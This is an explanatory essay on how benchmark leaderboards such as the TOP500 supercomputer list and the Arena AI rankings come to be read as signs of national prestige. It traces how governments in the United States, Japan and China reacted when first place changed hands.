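# Benchmark leaderboards as national prestige signals and their effect on the AI race

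## How a leaderboard comes to stand for a nation

In June 2026 a supercomputer in Shenzhen called LineShine took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful computers. In July Kimi K3, an AI model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on a list that ranks models by how well they write the visible parts of websites and apps. A good deal of the press read both lists as standings in a contest between China and the United States.

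Supercomputer rankings came to stand for nations before AI leaderboards did. *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (Associated Press, 2026), a report on the June TOP500 result, noted that people sometimes take the list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. A prestige signal is an achievement that people value for what it shows others about a country's standing, apart from any practical use. How a test score becomes one matters because governments may spend money and write rules in response.

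### Scores and ranks

A benchmark is a fixed task, or set of tasks, used to score and compare different systems. For the TOP500, the task is solving a very large set of equations. For AI models, it may be mathematics problems or programming jobs. On the website Arena, users see two answers side by side and vote for the better one without knowing which models wrote them. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks the systems by score.

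A model's rank is much easier to report than its score. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points on Arena's front-end coding list, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Readers have to know how Arena computes its ratings to judge whether a 48-point lead is large, but they can understand "first place" without any explanation.

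The World Bank added ranks to its Ease of Doing Business index to press governments to reform. The index measured how far each country's regulations helped or hindered firms, and for the first few years, from 2001, the Bank published the data without ranking countries. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes the staff's reasoning from 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win", and that politicians and journalists understand a single rank easily, which creates pressure to reform.

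A ranking doesn't show how far apart the entries are. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* compares the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. The contest has thirty questions a year, so the gap is about a fifth of one question, but a ranked list would still place DeepSeek-R1 above o1.

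### From score to policy

Six steps lead from a test result to a government decision. Someone runs a system on a benchmark and gets a score. The leaderboard's operators rank the scores. They, or a journalist, attach a country to each system. A headline then presents the result as the country's. Officials, companies and lobbyists use it to argue for policies, perhaps more public money, tighter export controls or lighter regulation. Finally, somebody builds or funds the next system, sometimes with the leaderboard in mind, and that system gets a score too.

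One step happens in headlines, where a company's model comes to represent its country. When Kimi K3 came out, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) presented one company's model as an advance for "Chinese AI". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) didn't name the company. Neither title is exactly false, but people who read only the title get a claim about two countries without learning what the model did.

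Well before that summer, American officials and AI companies were describing AI as a race with China and using that to argue against serious regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents. One of its examples, from the record of a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", is the claim that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules. Google told the federal government that policy decisions would settle the outcome of a global competition. According to the paper, once policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, the case against serious regulation becomes very hard to resist. That case needs some sign that the rival is close, and a published ranking is one of the most convenient.

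Few benchmark scores go on to influence government spending, and most never reach a newspaper. The influence on spending is also the hardest step to prove, because a ministry that pays for a supercomputer also wants it for research or weapons work. A ranking probably has its main effect earlier, on what people assume. State of AI describes leaderboards as something that buyers, policymakers and the press use to coordinate their beliefs about who leads. Before Kimi K3 appeared, it said that a Chinese lead would require first place on a major leaderboard covering broad ability, not a win on a narrow task. The front-end coding result did not meet that test but still made headlines.

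### Why a company's model carries a flag

Supercomputers are usually easy to label by country. The table in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) has a country column, and LineShine is a clear case because it is housed in a National Supercomputing Centre and runs on a custom Chinese processor. But companies own some of the top ten machines, including those ranked sixth (the Italian energy firm Eni) and seventh (Microsoft) in June.

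AI models are harder to assign to countries, because companies make nearly all of them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia. It also counts 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. It credits a country with a model if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works at an institution based there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' primary organisation instead. If an American company wrote a paper with one co-author at a university in Toronto, Canada would also be credited with the model under Stanford's rule, but most likely not under Our World in Data's. Ownership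 is a further complication, because Stanford HAI's tally by organisation lists the research of DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under Google.

There are still decent reasons to use a national label. A company answers to one government above others, and that government can subsidise it, restrict its exports or demand its help. It is sensible for an official in Washington to ask what Beijing could do with Moonshot's model.

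A model's success is hard to credit to one country, because the chips and training data behind it can come from others. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all leading AI chips. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Axios reports that Chinese companies have also obtained restricted American chips through smuggling networks. If Anthropic's accusation is right, part of what the July headlines credited to China came from American laboratories.

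Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run the model, though some licences limit its use. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as a model of this kind. Once the weights are published, an American firm with enough hardware can run the model just as a Chinese firm can. Publication therefore narrows the difference in what the two countries can do, but the prestige stays with the country credited with the model.

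### Prestige and capability

Scholars of international relations distinguish a state's power, meaning what it can do, from its prestige. In 1981 the American political scientist Robert Gilpin defined prestige as a state's reputation for power, particularly military power. It depends on what other states think the state can do and would be willing to do. Prestige is useful because a state that others believe to be strong can often get its way without fighting. Gilpin also held that these beliefs lag behind changes in power, so a rising state may be stronger than others think, and a declining one weaker.

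Barnhart (2022) argues in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* that a state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. A secret breakthrough may therefore make a country safer, but it earns no prestige. Barnhart concludes that a prestigious achievement must be exclusive, since one that anyone can copy impresses nobody. It must also draw attention, and people who are not experts must be able to see what it means.

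Barnhart's main case is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was a crude device that Soviet scientists built in a month in order to be first, and the battery in its simple radio transmitter died after three weeks. American officials thought they learned nothing new from it about Soviet military strength. Thirty-eight days earlier, the Soviet Union had announced missiles that could reach any part of the globe. The missiles were a far more serious matter for American security, but the foreign press paid them relatively little attention, whereas people could hear Sputnik on their radios. By 1960 the United States had more and better satellites in orbit, but newspapers still complained that it was losing the contest for the world's admiration. President Kennedy responded with the Moon landing, a project chosen for how it would look, in a programme that took over 4% of the federal budget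 at its height.

Some of this spending makes sense only as display. Lilach Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige*, compares showy space programmes and weapons that a country cannot maintain to Veblen goods, luxury items that people want more as the price goes up because the expense shows who can afford them. A supercomputer built to top a list could fit that description. Recent AI models fit it less well. Much of the stir around DeepSeek-R1 came from its reported training cost, a fraction of what its rivals had spent, so the rare achievement was the low cost.

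Barnhart doubted in 2022 that AI would bring prestige as smoothly as spaceflight had, because its major breakthroughs, though exclusive enough, were hard for outsiders to see and understand. Public leaderboards partly remove that obstacle. First place is exclusive by definition, appears on a public page with a date, and takes no expertise to read. A ranked system can also be useful in its own right. Motives mix, as Barnhart grants, and a nuclear weapon or a fast computer can bring both security and admiration. But a system can bring one without the other, and experts who spoke to Reuters (2026) after the June list thought that LineShine's rank might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than its position in AI.

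### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The World Bank's Doing Business index is an example. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia declared that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010. A London School of Economics blog post (2021) counts over seventy countries that set up reform committees around the Bank's indicators. Within a year of the first rankings, many governments were asking the Bank how to improve their rank rather than how to regulate better. Some of the reforms surely helped businesses, but a higher rank no longer showed whether they had, since a government could pick whichever changes raised its rank. The Bank dropped the index in 2021, after an inquiry into irregularities in its data.

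An AI developer can also target the benchmark score itself. The most direct way is contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the model's training data, often by accident. The score then overstates how well the model handles new problems. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the organisers keep from developers.

Leaderboards are meant to show the frontier, the most capable AI models at a given time. The term normally refers to publicly released models, since a company may keep a stronger model private, and a public list would not show it. Even so, the term is loose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, when it was released. This measures the effort put into a model rather than its performance, so a model can top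 a leaderboard without meeting the definition.

### Is there a race?

Race dynamics are the ways rivals' beliefs about each other's progress change their speed, spending and caution. Even a false belief can start them, since a side that wrongly thinks the other is about to overtake it may hurry.

Whether the United States and China are in a race over AI is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of China racing the United States to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance through it comes almost entirely from people and institutions tied to the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar objection, that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race towards AI as capable as people across the board is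 among mostly American companies.

Some evidence supports the other side. China's 2017 national AI strategy, which Barnhart discusses, set the goal of overtaking the United States and leading the world in AI innovation by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account by journalists who found that their background conversations with President Biden's senior staff always came back to beating China, whatever officials said in public.

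These positions conflict less than they seem to. Planning to lead an industry by 2030 is less ambitious than rushing to build superintelligence, and most of the disagreement is over which of the two to call a "race". The choice of word still has practical consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race takes hold. A leaderboard that lists a country beside each name is an easy way to spread that story.

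## How the TOP500 ranks supercomputers and what it rewards

LineShine's first place on the TOP500 is based on a single run of High Performance Linpack (HPL), an equation-solving test. The run took about four and a half hours. The list ranks machines only by how fast they calculate during this test.

HPL became the TOP500's benchmark partly by chance. Linpack was a software package for matrix problems, and its 1979 user's guide had an appendix of timings on 23 computers so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident".

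### What HPL computes

The equations have the form Ax = b. Here A is a matrix, a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns, b is a list of n known numbers, and x is the list of n unknowns. The matrix is dense, which means that practically none of its entries are zero. A run goes like this:

1. The program fills A and b with random numbers.
2. It factors A by Gaussian elimination, the school method of subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until the unknowns drop out one by one.
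3. It works back through the simplified equations to find x.
4. It puts x into the original equations and checks the error against a fixed limit. All the arithmetic has to use 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits.

The standard count for this work is (2/3)n³ + 2n² additions and multiplications. The factoring step accounts for the n³ term, and therefore nearly all of the operations. The machine's score, which the TOP500 calls Rmax, is the count divided by the time taken.

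Jack Dongarra (2026), who helped write Linpack and co-founded the TOP500, gives LineShine's n as 37,647,359 in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. The first term is then about 3.56 × 10²² operations, and the second adds less than one part in ten million. LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s, where one exaflop/s is a billion billion operations per second. At that speed the job takes roughly 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours.

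The operator chooses n, which strongly affects the measured speed. Doubling n makes the matrix four times as big but requires eight times as much arithmetic, so on a larger problem the processors do more calculating for each number they fetch. Netlib's *HPL Frequently Asked Questions* therefore advises running the largest problem that fits in memory, with 80% of the total as a first guess. If n is too large, the machine starts swapping data out to disk and slows down. LineShine's matrix, at eight bytes a number, took up about 11.3 of the system's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest machine from 2002 to 2004, ran at full speed with n a little over a million, but at half that speed with n around 265,000.

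Operators also decide how to divide the matrix into blocks and distribute them over the processors, and they may replace the factoring and solving code with their own. But TOP500 forbids Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because a machine using it would get credit for arithmetic it never did.

The list also gives each machine's Rpeak, the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle, which is calculated without running the machine. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which covers the June list, LineShine has an Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s and reached 80% of it. El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, has a higher Rpeak of 2.821 exaflop/s, but its Rmax of 1.809 is 64% of that. If the list ranked machines by Rpeak, the United States would still have been first.

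### What HPL leaves out

A modern processor can calculate much faster than its memory can supply it with numbers. HPL scores mostly don't reflect this limit, because programmers can arrange the elimination as a series of multiplications of small blocks, and the processor can use each block many times after fetching it.

*Memory Bandwidth Requirements of the HPL benchmark* (University of Texas at Austin, 2014) reports measurements of one eight-core processor running HPL. The processor performed about 165 billion operations a second while moving only 15 gigabytes a second to and from memory, well under the 38 or so that the memory could sustain. It therefore performed about 88 operations for every 64-bit number moved, whereas programs that simulate weather or airflow often perform only a few.

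In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) argued that the TOP500's reliance on the HPL benchmark had become a serious problem. In the early 1990s, a machine's HPL ranking was a good guide to its ranking on real scientific programs, and manufacturers who designed for HPL improved performance on both. By 2013 the link had weakened, especially for programs that solve differential equations, which access memory irregularly. Designing for HPL could now lead to choices that were wrong for real programs.

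Dongarra and Heroux gave the example of Titan, an American machine that led the list in November 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes (the individual computers in a supercomputer) had an ordinary processor with 32 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor, or GPU, with 6. The HPL run kept all the data and arithmetic on the GPUs. Scientists who moved a program to Titan usually started on the ordinary processors and moved parts of it to the GPUs later, so few of them would at first use the machine the way HPL did. Dongarra and Heroux still wanted to keep HPL because it has a long record, is a good stress test, and is understood by people outside the field.

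### Three other rankings

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark was proposed as the basis for a second ranking. Like Linpack, it solves a set of equations, but the matrix is sparse, with about 25 nonzero entries in each row. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly measures and reduces the error, instead of eliminating unknowns as Linpack does. At each step it looks up where the nonzero entries are, fetches them and does very little arithmetic with each. HPCG's *FAQ* bans compressing the matrix or storing it in a format that exploits its regular pattern, since either would reduce the data movement that the benchmark is meant to test.

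Scores are much lower on HPCG than on HPL. LineShine scored 22.00 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), or 1% of its HPL score. El Capitan scored 17.41 petaflop/s, also about 1%. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, scored 16.00 petaflop/s, or 3.6% of its HPL score. It is only a fifth as fast as LineShine on HPL but nearly three quarters as fast on HPCG.

HPL-MxP uses HPL's dense equations but allows mixed precision. The machine computes mostly with short numbers, often 16 bits long, to get a rough answer quickly, then corrects that answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. This is closer to AI work than HPL is, because AI models tolerate rough numbers well and developers train and run them mostly at 16 bits or fewer. However, the benchmark still involves solving equations, not training a model.

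On HPL-MxP, LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, behind the American machines El Capitan (16.7), Aurora and Frontier. It beat Germany's JUPITER Booster by less than a thousandth of an exaflop/s, although its HPL score is more than double JUPITER's. The margin was small because LineShine's hardware gains less from using shorter numbers. It has no GPUs, and by Dongarra's figures its peak speed only doubles each time the numbers halve in length, from 2.7 exaflop/s at 64 bits to 5.4 at 32 and about 11 at 16. This limited its possible gain over HPL to fourfold, and it achieved 3.6-fold. El Capitan gained about ninefold, and CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan with recent Nvidia AI chips, gained 24-fold.

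The Green500 ranks the same machines by HPL performance per watt. Its leader in June was KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse that ranked 446th on the TOP500. LineShine ran about 22% faster than El Capitan but used 42% more power. According to TOP500, small machines tend to do better on the Green500 than large ones built from the same parts. KAIROS did beat two larger systems of identical design, but the larger of those two was more efficient than the smaller, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

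First place in June 2026 moved with the benchmark:

| Ranking | What the score rewards | First place | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 (HPL) | 64-bit arithmetic | LineShine, China: 2.198 exaflop/s | 1st |
| HPCG | Memory and data movement | LineShine, China: 22.00 petaflop/s | 1st |
| HPL-MxP | Arithmetic at reduced precision | El Capitan, United States: 16.7 exaflop/s | 4th: 7.92 exaflop/s |
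| Green500 | HPL speed per watt | KAIROS, France: 73.28 gigaflops per watt | Outside the top ten: 52.07 gigaflops per watt |

LineShine kept its HPL and HPCG titles in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* points out that Western laboratories now design for the mixed-precision work in which LineShine came fourth. The third row of the table is more relevant to AI, and the second is probably more relevant to climate models.

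### Machines built for the test

Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place for China in June 2016, is the usual example of a machine that does better on HPL than on other measures. It scored 93 petaflop/s, three times the previous leader's score, but had only 1.3 petabytes of memory. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) compared it with Japan's 10-petaflop K computer, which had 1.4 petabytes, or about ten times as much memory relative to its speed. Feldman added that a more reasonable amount of memory would have made TaihuLight draw significantly more power, so the shortage also improved its energy efficiency.

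TaihuLight scored 0.371 petaflop/s on HPCG, which was 0.4% of its HPL score and 0.3% of its peak. In an interview with the SC16 supercomputing conference (2016), Dongarra compared this with 1.2% of peak for Titan and 1.1% for Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that TaihuLight had replaced at the top of the TOP500. He said TaihuLight was "a lot slower" for applications that move a lot of data.

Dongarra also defended TaihuLight as "not just a stunt machine", pointing to three scientific programs that each used around 8 million of its 10.6 million cores and were finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for large-scale computing. Chinese teams won the prize in 2016 with an atmospheric simulation and in 2017 with an earthquake simulation, as Ma (2026) recalls in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

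The finalists' speeds support both the criticism and the defence, because TaihuLight did excellent work on some problems but was poorly suited to others. Two of the programs sustained 30 to 40 petaflop/s, at least a third of the HPL speed, which is very good for scientific programs. The third, the atmospheric model, ran at about 1.5 petaflop/s that June, less than 2% of the HPL speed.

LineShine seems better balanced than TaihuLight. By Dongarra's figures, its fastest memory can deliver about 66 bytes for every thousand operations at peak speed, compared with 45 for TaihuLight, though each processor has only 32 gigabytes of that memory. Researchers used LineShine for 14 Gordon Bell submissions this year, three of which became finalists for the main prize.

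One application in Dongarra's report gives a rough check on the benchmarks. A simulation of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, ran at 24.44 petaflop/s on about four fifths of LineShine. That is close to the machine's HPCG score and about a ninetieth of its HPL score. Other kinds of programs will run much faster, but a scientist planning this simulation would have learned far more from the HPCG list.

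Some operators have chosen not to submit their machines to the TOP500. The best known is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which declined to submit its large Blue Waters machine. According to HPCwire's *Alternatives Emerge as Linpack Loses Ground* (2013), the centre chose to concentrate on the performance of real applications rather than on meeting Linpack targets. A centre with a fixed budget has less left for memory and networks if it spends more on arithmetic speed. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, still counts the centre among those that boycott the list, and notes that such centres may run HPL anyway to test new equipment.

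### Which machines the list leaves out

A country's total on the TOP500 depends on who submits systems. In November 2017 China had 202 systems, up from 160 in June, and the United States had 143, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2017). Many of the new systems had little to do with science. Over the same period, the Chinese server maker Inspur went from 20 entries to 56, and its competitor Sugon from 44 to 51. One Sugon cluster in TOP500's *Green500 List* (2017) belongs to a site identified only as "Internet Company", and its nodes are connected by 10-gigabit Ethernet, which is ordinary in commercial data centres.

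Such machines can make the list because HPL puts relatively little load on memory and networks. One Chinese cluster of this type, listed as "Service Provider T", was still at number 439 in June 2026. It got 51% of its peak speed on HPL, while the machines ranked just above it got about 70%. The Next Platform complained that clusters from telecoms and service providers had knocked "a whole bunch of real HPC [high-performance computing] machines" off the list, and argued that the ranking should be for scientific computing and similar work. The clusters had broken no rule, though, since they were real computers that had run the test.

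A country's system count also doesn't reflect the size of its systems. The slowest machine on the June 2026 list scored 2.66 petaflop/s, so LineShine is more than 800 times as fast, yet each adds one to its country's total. In an earlier edition, most of China's new entries were small. EPCC's *Top500*, a commentary on that edition from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported that China's number of systems had grown by around 7% while its share of the list's total performance had risen by less than 2%.

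Participation in the TOP500 is voluntary. Operators run HPL and submit the results, and machines without a submission do not appear. China's total had slipped only to 173 by June 2022, against 126 for the United States, but its most powerful new computers were already missing. In South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Dongarra said that nobody had submitted benchmark runs for two of them, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Frontier led that edition as the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop/s, the exascale threshold, but it was first only among submitted machines.

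After that the Chinese total fell to 47 in June 2025, by Wikipedia's count, and 30 in June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade (2026). In November 2026 Xinhua reported 18, which put China seventh, while the United States had 163. The total fell by nine tenths in four years because Chinese institutions largely stopped submitting new supercomputers amid American export restrictions, and old ones dropped off as the entry threshold rose. It does not mean that China lost that many machines.

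The latest fall in China's total shows the mechanism. Only 27 systems joined the list in November, so only 27 left it, and if both counts are right, at least 12 of those that left were Chinese. TOP500 (2026) reported no big Chinese system other than LineShine. China now has the fastest machine on the list and one of its smallest totals in years, but neither is a good estimate of how much computing power the country has.

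The American machines missing from the list are mainly AI systems. Microsoft has a machine in the top ten, but most cloud companies don't submit theirs, as a Reuters story in The Standard (2026) explains. The gap was plain by mid-2023, when Nvidia was selling large numbers of its H100 AI chips. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) pointed out that a company with fewer than ten of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers could have made the list. Only four H100 systems were on it, and the highest-ranked was Nvidia's own.

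In a 2025 study cited in the Reuters story, Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim estimated that Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for AI work, was already likely more powerful than El Capitan, which then ranked first. Because this was an estimate and not an HPL result, it doesn't show exactly where Colossus would have ranked. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine, the "world's fastest" computer, would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their systems.

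## How governments reacted when the supercomputer ranking changed hands

First place on the TOP500 has passed from one country to another ten times since 2002. Politicians have cited some of these changes in speeches, and new funding has followed a few of them. The ranking may not have caused that spending, because a large supercomputer takes several years to plan, fund and install. A government that announces one soon after losing first place has often decided on it beforehand.

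### The Earth Simulator and the American task force

In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator entered the list at 35.9 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s), while the best American machine had reached 7.2. Dongarra told the New York Times that the United States had a "Computenik" on its hands.

The design of Japan's Earth Simulator gave American officials better reason to worry than its rank did. Japan had paid for a custom machine to model the climate and earthquakes, while American laboratories had mostly assembled theirs from commercially available parts. The House Committee on Science, in *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004), explained that using these parts had made American machines cheaper to develop but less suited to certain research questions. The Energy Department's Office of Science wrote that the Earth Simulator had created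 a "science gap", and proposed investments to "regain and sustain the lead". The House committee added that most experts still considered the United States highly competitive.

In March 2003 the White House science office set up the High-End Computing Revitalization Task Force to write a five-year plan, according to *Revitalizing High End Computing* (2004), a presentation by NITRD, the federal computing research programme. About 60 officials took part. Route Fifty's *Task force pushes forward on supercomputing coordination* (2003) called the task force one of several federal responses to the Earth Simulator. OODA Loop (2003) reported that an official at the government's ocean and weather agency traced it instead to a paragraph in the fiscal 2004 budget documents. Both accounts may be right, since budget officials published that paragraph about eight months after the Earth Simulator took first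 place.

Some of the work had started before the Earth Simulator appeared on the list. In August 2001, ten months earlier, the Energy Department had asked its advisers to review its computing needs, according to ASCAC's *High-Performance Computational Needs and Capabilities in the Office of Science* (2004).

Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, did not accept that the United States had fallen behind. She called being number one "a silly way to measure leadership". American companies had built roughly 90% of the machines on the list at the time. Crawford also said that big computers took only 12 to 16% of the budget of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons simulation programme. Most of the rest paid for staff and software.

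The ranking came up in Congress in July 2004, when the House debated a bill on high-end computing. The bill's sponsor, Judy Biggert, said the country could "recapture the distinction of being home to the world's most powerful computer" (Congressional Record, *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004*, 2004). The bill defined a "leadership system" by its performance on scientific and engineering problems. In its report on the bill, the House committee explained that such a machine should be among the top few in the world both on tests such as Linpack and on real scientific programs.

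The bill authorised only $165 million over three years, while federal agencies had budgeted $862.6 million for high-performance computing in 2003 alone. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress votes the money separately. *The Federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (Figliola, 2004) reports that the president proposed cutting federal computing research from $2.2 billion in fiscal 2004 to $2.0 billion in 2005.

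Before the House voted, the Energy Department had chosen a team led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to build the main new machine. IBM's BlueGene/L also returned the United States to first place in early November 2004, before the bill, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 108–423* (2004), became law on November 30. IBM and Livermore had announced BlueGene/L in November 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running.

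So the Act did not win back the title, although Oak Ridge's Jaguar did reach first place five years later. The Act's more lasting contribution was to make the Energy Department open its largest machines to outside researchers, who compete for time on them. In the same period the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, argued in *Getting Up to Speed* (National Academies, 2005) for more investment on grounds of national security and scientific discovery. It held that the returns would greatly exceed the cost, though it admitted that the benefits were hard to quantify.

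Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said in a 2010 talk, *Current State of HPC in the United States*, that carrying out the Council's recommendations and the task force's plan had led to the strong position of American supercomputing. His laboratory benefited from the resulting funding, but the claim is plausible. In this case the ranking drew attention to a weakness that scientists could confirm in their own work, which probably explains why the effect lasted after the United States regained the top spot.

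### "What is wrong with being second?"

In November 2009, Japan's new government, which had come to power promising to cut waste, held public hearings at which panels questioned officials about their spending. One of the programmes was a supercomputer, later known as the K computer, that the state research institute RIKEN was building in Kobe with Fujitsu at a planned cost of over 110 billion yen. Its developers were aiming for 10 petaflop/s and first place in the world.

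Renhō, a legislator from the governing party, asked why Japan needed to be first and what was wrong with being second. The project's defenders had invited that question by telling the panel that one of the project's major purposes was to give the public a dream by taking first place. The panel recommended a budget cut that would practically have stopped the project.

Nobel laureates protested, including RIKEN's president, Ryoji Noyori. In December the government restored most of the money, roughly 23 billion of the nearly 27 billion yen requested for the year. It also shifted the project's emphasis from ranking first to serving the scientists who would use the machine, and planned to link it with university computers across Japan.

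The K computer took first place in June 2011, before its engineers had finished installing it, and kept it until an American machine passed it a year later. Renhō's question was a fair one, since a year at the top is a poor return on 110 billion yen, though people often tell the story as a vindication of the scientists. A better defence of the machine is that it led the HPCG ranking from November 2016 through 2017, although TaihuLight was by then about nine times as fast on HPL. Although RIKEN set the goal for K's successor, Fugaku, in terms of real applications, some of which were to run up to 100 times as fast as on K, Fugaku also took first place on the TOP500.

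### Tianhe-1A and the advisers' warning

In November 2010, Tianhe-1A, in the Chinese city of Tianjin, took first place in the supercomputer ranking with 2.57 petaflop/s, ahead of Oak Ridge's Jaguar at 1.75, according to eWeek's *Supercomputer Battle Between U.S., China Heats Up*. China had never led the ranking before. Chinese engineers had designed the machine's internal network, but chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia did most of the arithmetic.

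Two months later, in *Remarks by the President in the State of the Union Address*, President Obama (2011) said that China had recently become home to "the world's fastest computer", mentioning it alongside a large solar research facility. Later in the speech he announced "our generation's Sputnik moment" and promised investment in biomedical research, information technology and especially clean energy, but not a faster supercomputer. The only other supercomputers he mentioned in that part of the speech were at Oak Ridge, where scientists were using them to get more power out of nuclear plants.

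Obama said in the speech that he had called two years earlier, well before Tianhe-1A, for research spending on the scale of the Space Race. The ranking gave him a new example, which any listener could understand, to support a policy he already favored.

The month before, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists, engineers and executives, had warned against chasing the title. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010) argues that HPL, the TOP500's benchmark, measures only one of the abilities the country needs. It adds that an "arms race" for the highest score could be very costly and could take money from the basic research that might let the United States "leapfrog" its competitors. Presenting the report, the computer scientist David Shaw said the race for the top spot "may not be a good use of funds", according to insideHPC's *PCAST report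 supercomputing arms race may be the wrong path forward* (2010).

PCAST also argued against the obvious remedy, which is to replace HPL with a better test. It gave several reasons why no small set of fixed numbers would do for ranking countries:

- Government and science need computers for an ever wider range of tasks.
- The part of a machine that limits its speed changes from task to task, and also over time as some components improve faster than others.
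- The breakthroughs that put a country ahead may come in a direction that nobody thought to measure.

PCAST cited an example from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms sped it up a further 43,000 times. An arithmetic speed test would have measured only the gain from faster processors.

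PCAST objected to using benchmark numbers to rank nations, but it did not oppose large machines or all measurement. It thought falling far behind on benchmarks of real practical importance would be imprudent, and it saw a use for specific targets within research programmes, such as the time needed to finish a given calculation or to write a program.

Several of the critics would gain from more research money or had built machines that HPL rated poorly. Shaw's company had made a special-purpose computer for simulating proteins. Gropp (2011) disclosed in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* that he had helped draft the PCAST report. He was also a leading researcher on Blue Waters, the Illinois machine that its owners later kept off the list. Still, Gropp was right that buying a machine solely to top the ranking would not give scientists the tools they needed.

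The US government did not rush to buy a faster machine. As of November 2011, it had yet to set a budget for developing exascale machines (Cargo Business News, 2011). The United States regained first place in June 2012 with Sequoia at Livermore, but IBM had announced that machine in February 2009, before China took the lead in 2010. Crawford repeated her argument that a TOP500 rank is a poor measure of leadership to a public audience in San Francisco, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (2011).

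### Refused chips and Chinese processors

China regained the lead in June 2013 with Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou that ran on Intel processors. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the Guangzhou centre and three other Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, which meant that exports to them needed a licence. The department said it believed that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were supporting nuclear explosive activities. It then refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

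Both machines the department named had led the TOP500. The department said it acted because of how they were used, and a computer doesn't need to top a ranking to simulate a nuclear explosion. But the ranking had made both machines famous and published details of their hardware, so it may well have helped draw attention to them. The public record doesn't show how much.

In June 2016, 16 months after the refusal, TaihuLight took first place on processors designed in China. Work on them must have begun before the refusal, because 16 months is too short to design a new processor, manufacture 40,960 of them and install them. Chinese engineers had also run an earlier Sunway machine on home-designed processors in 2011. The refusal more clearly changed Tianhe-2, whose engineers later upgraded it with Chinese accelerators instead of the Intel parts. The upgraded machine was still ninth on the list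 in 2022.

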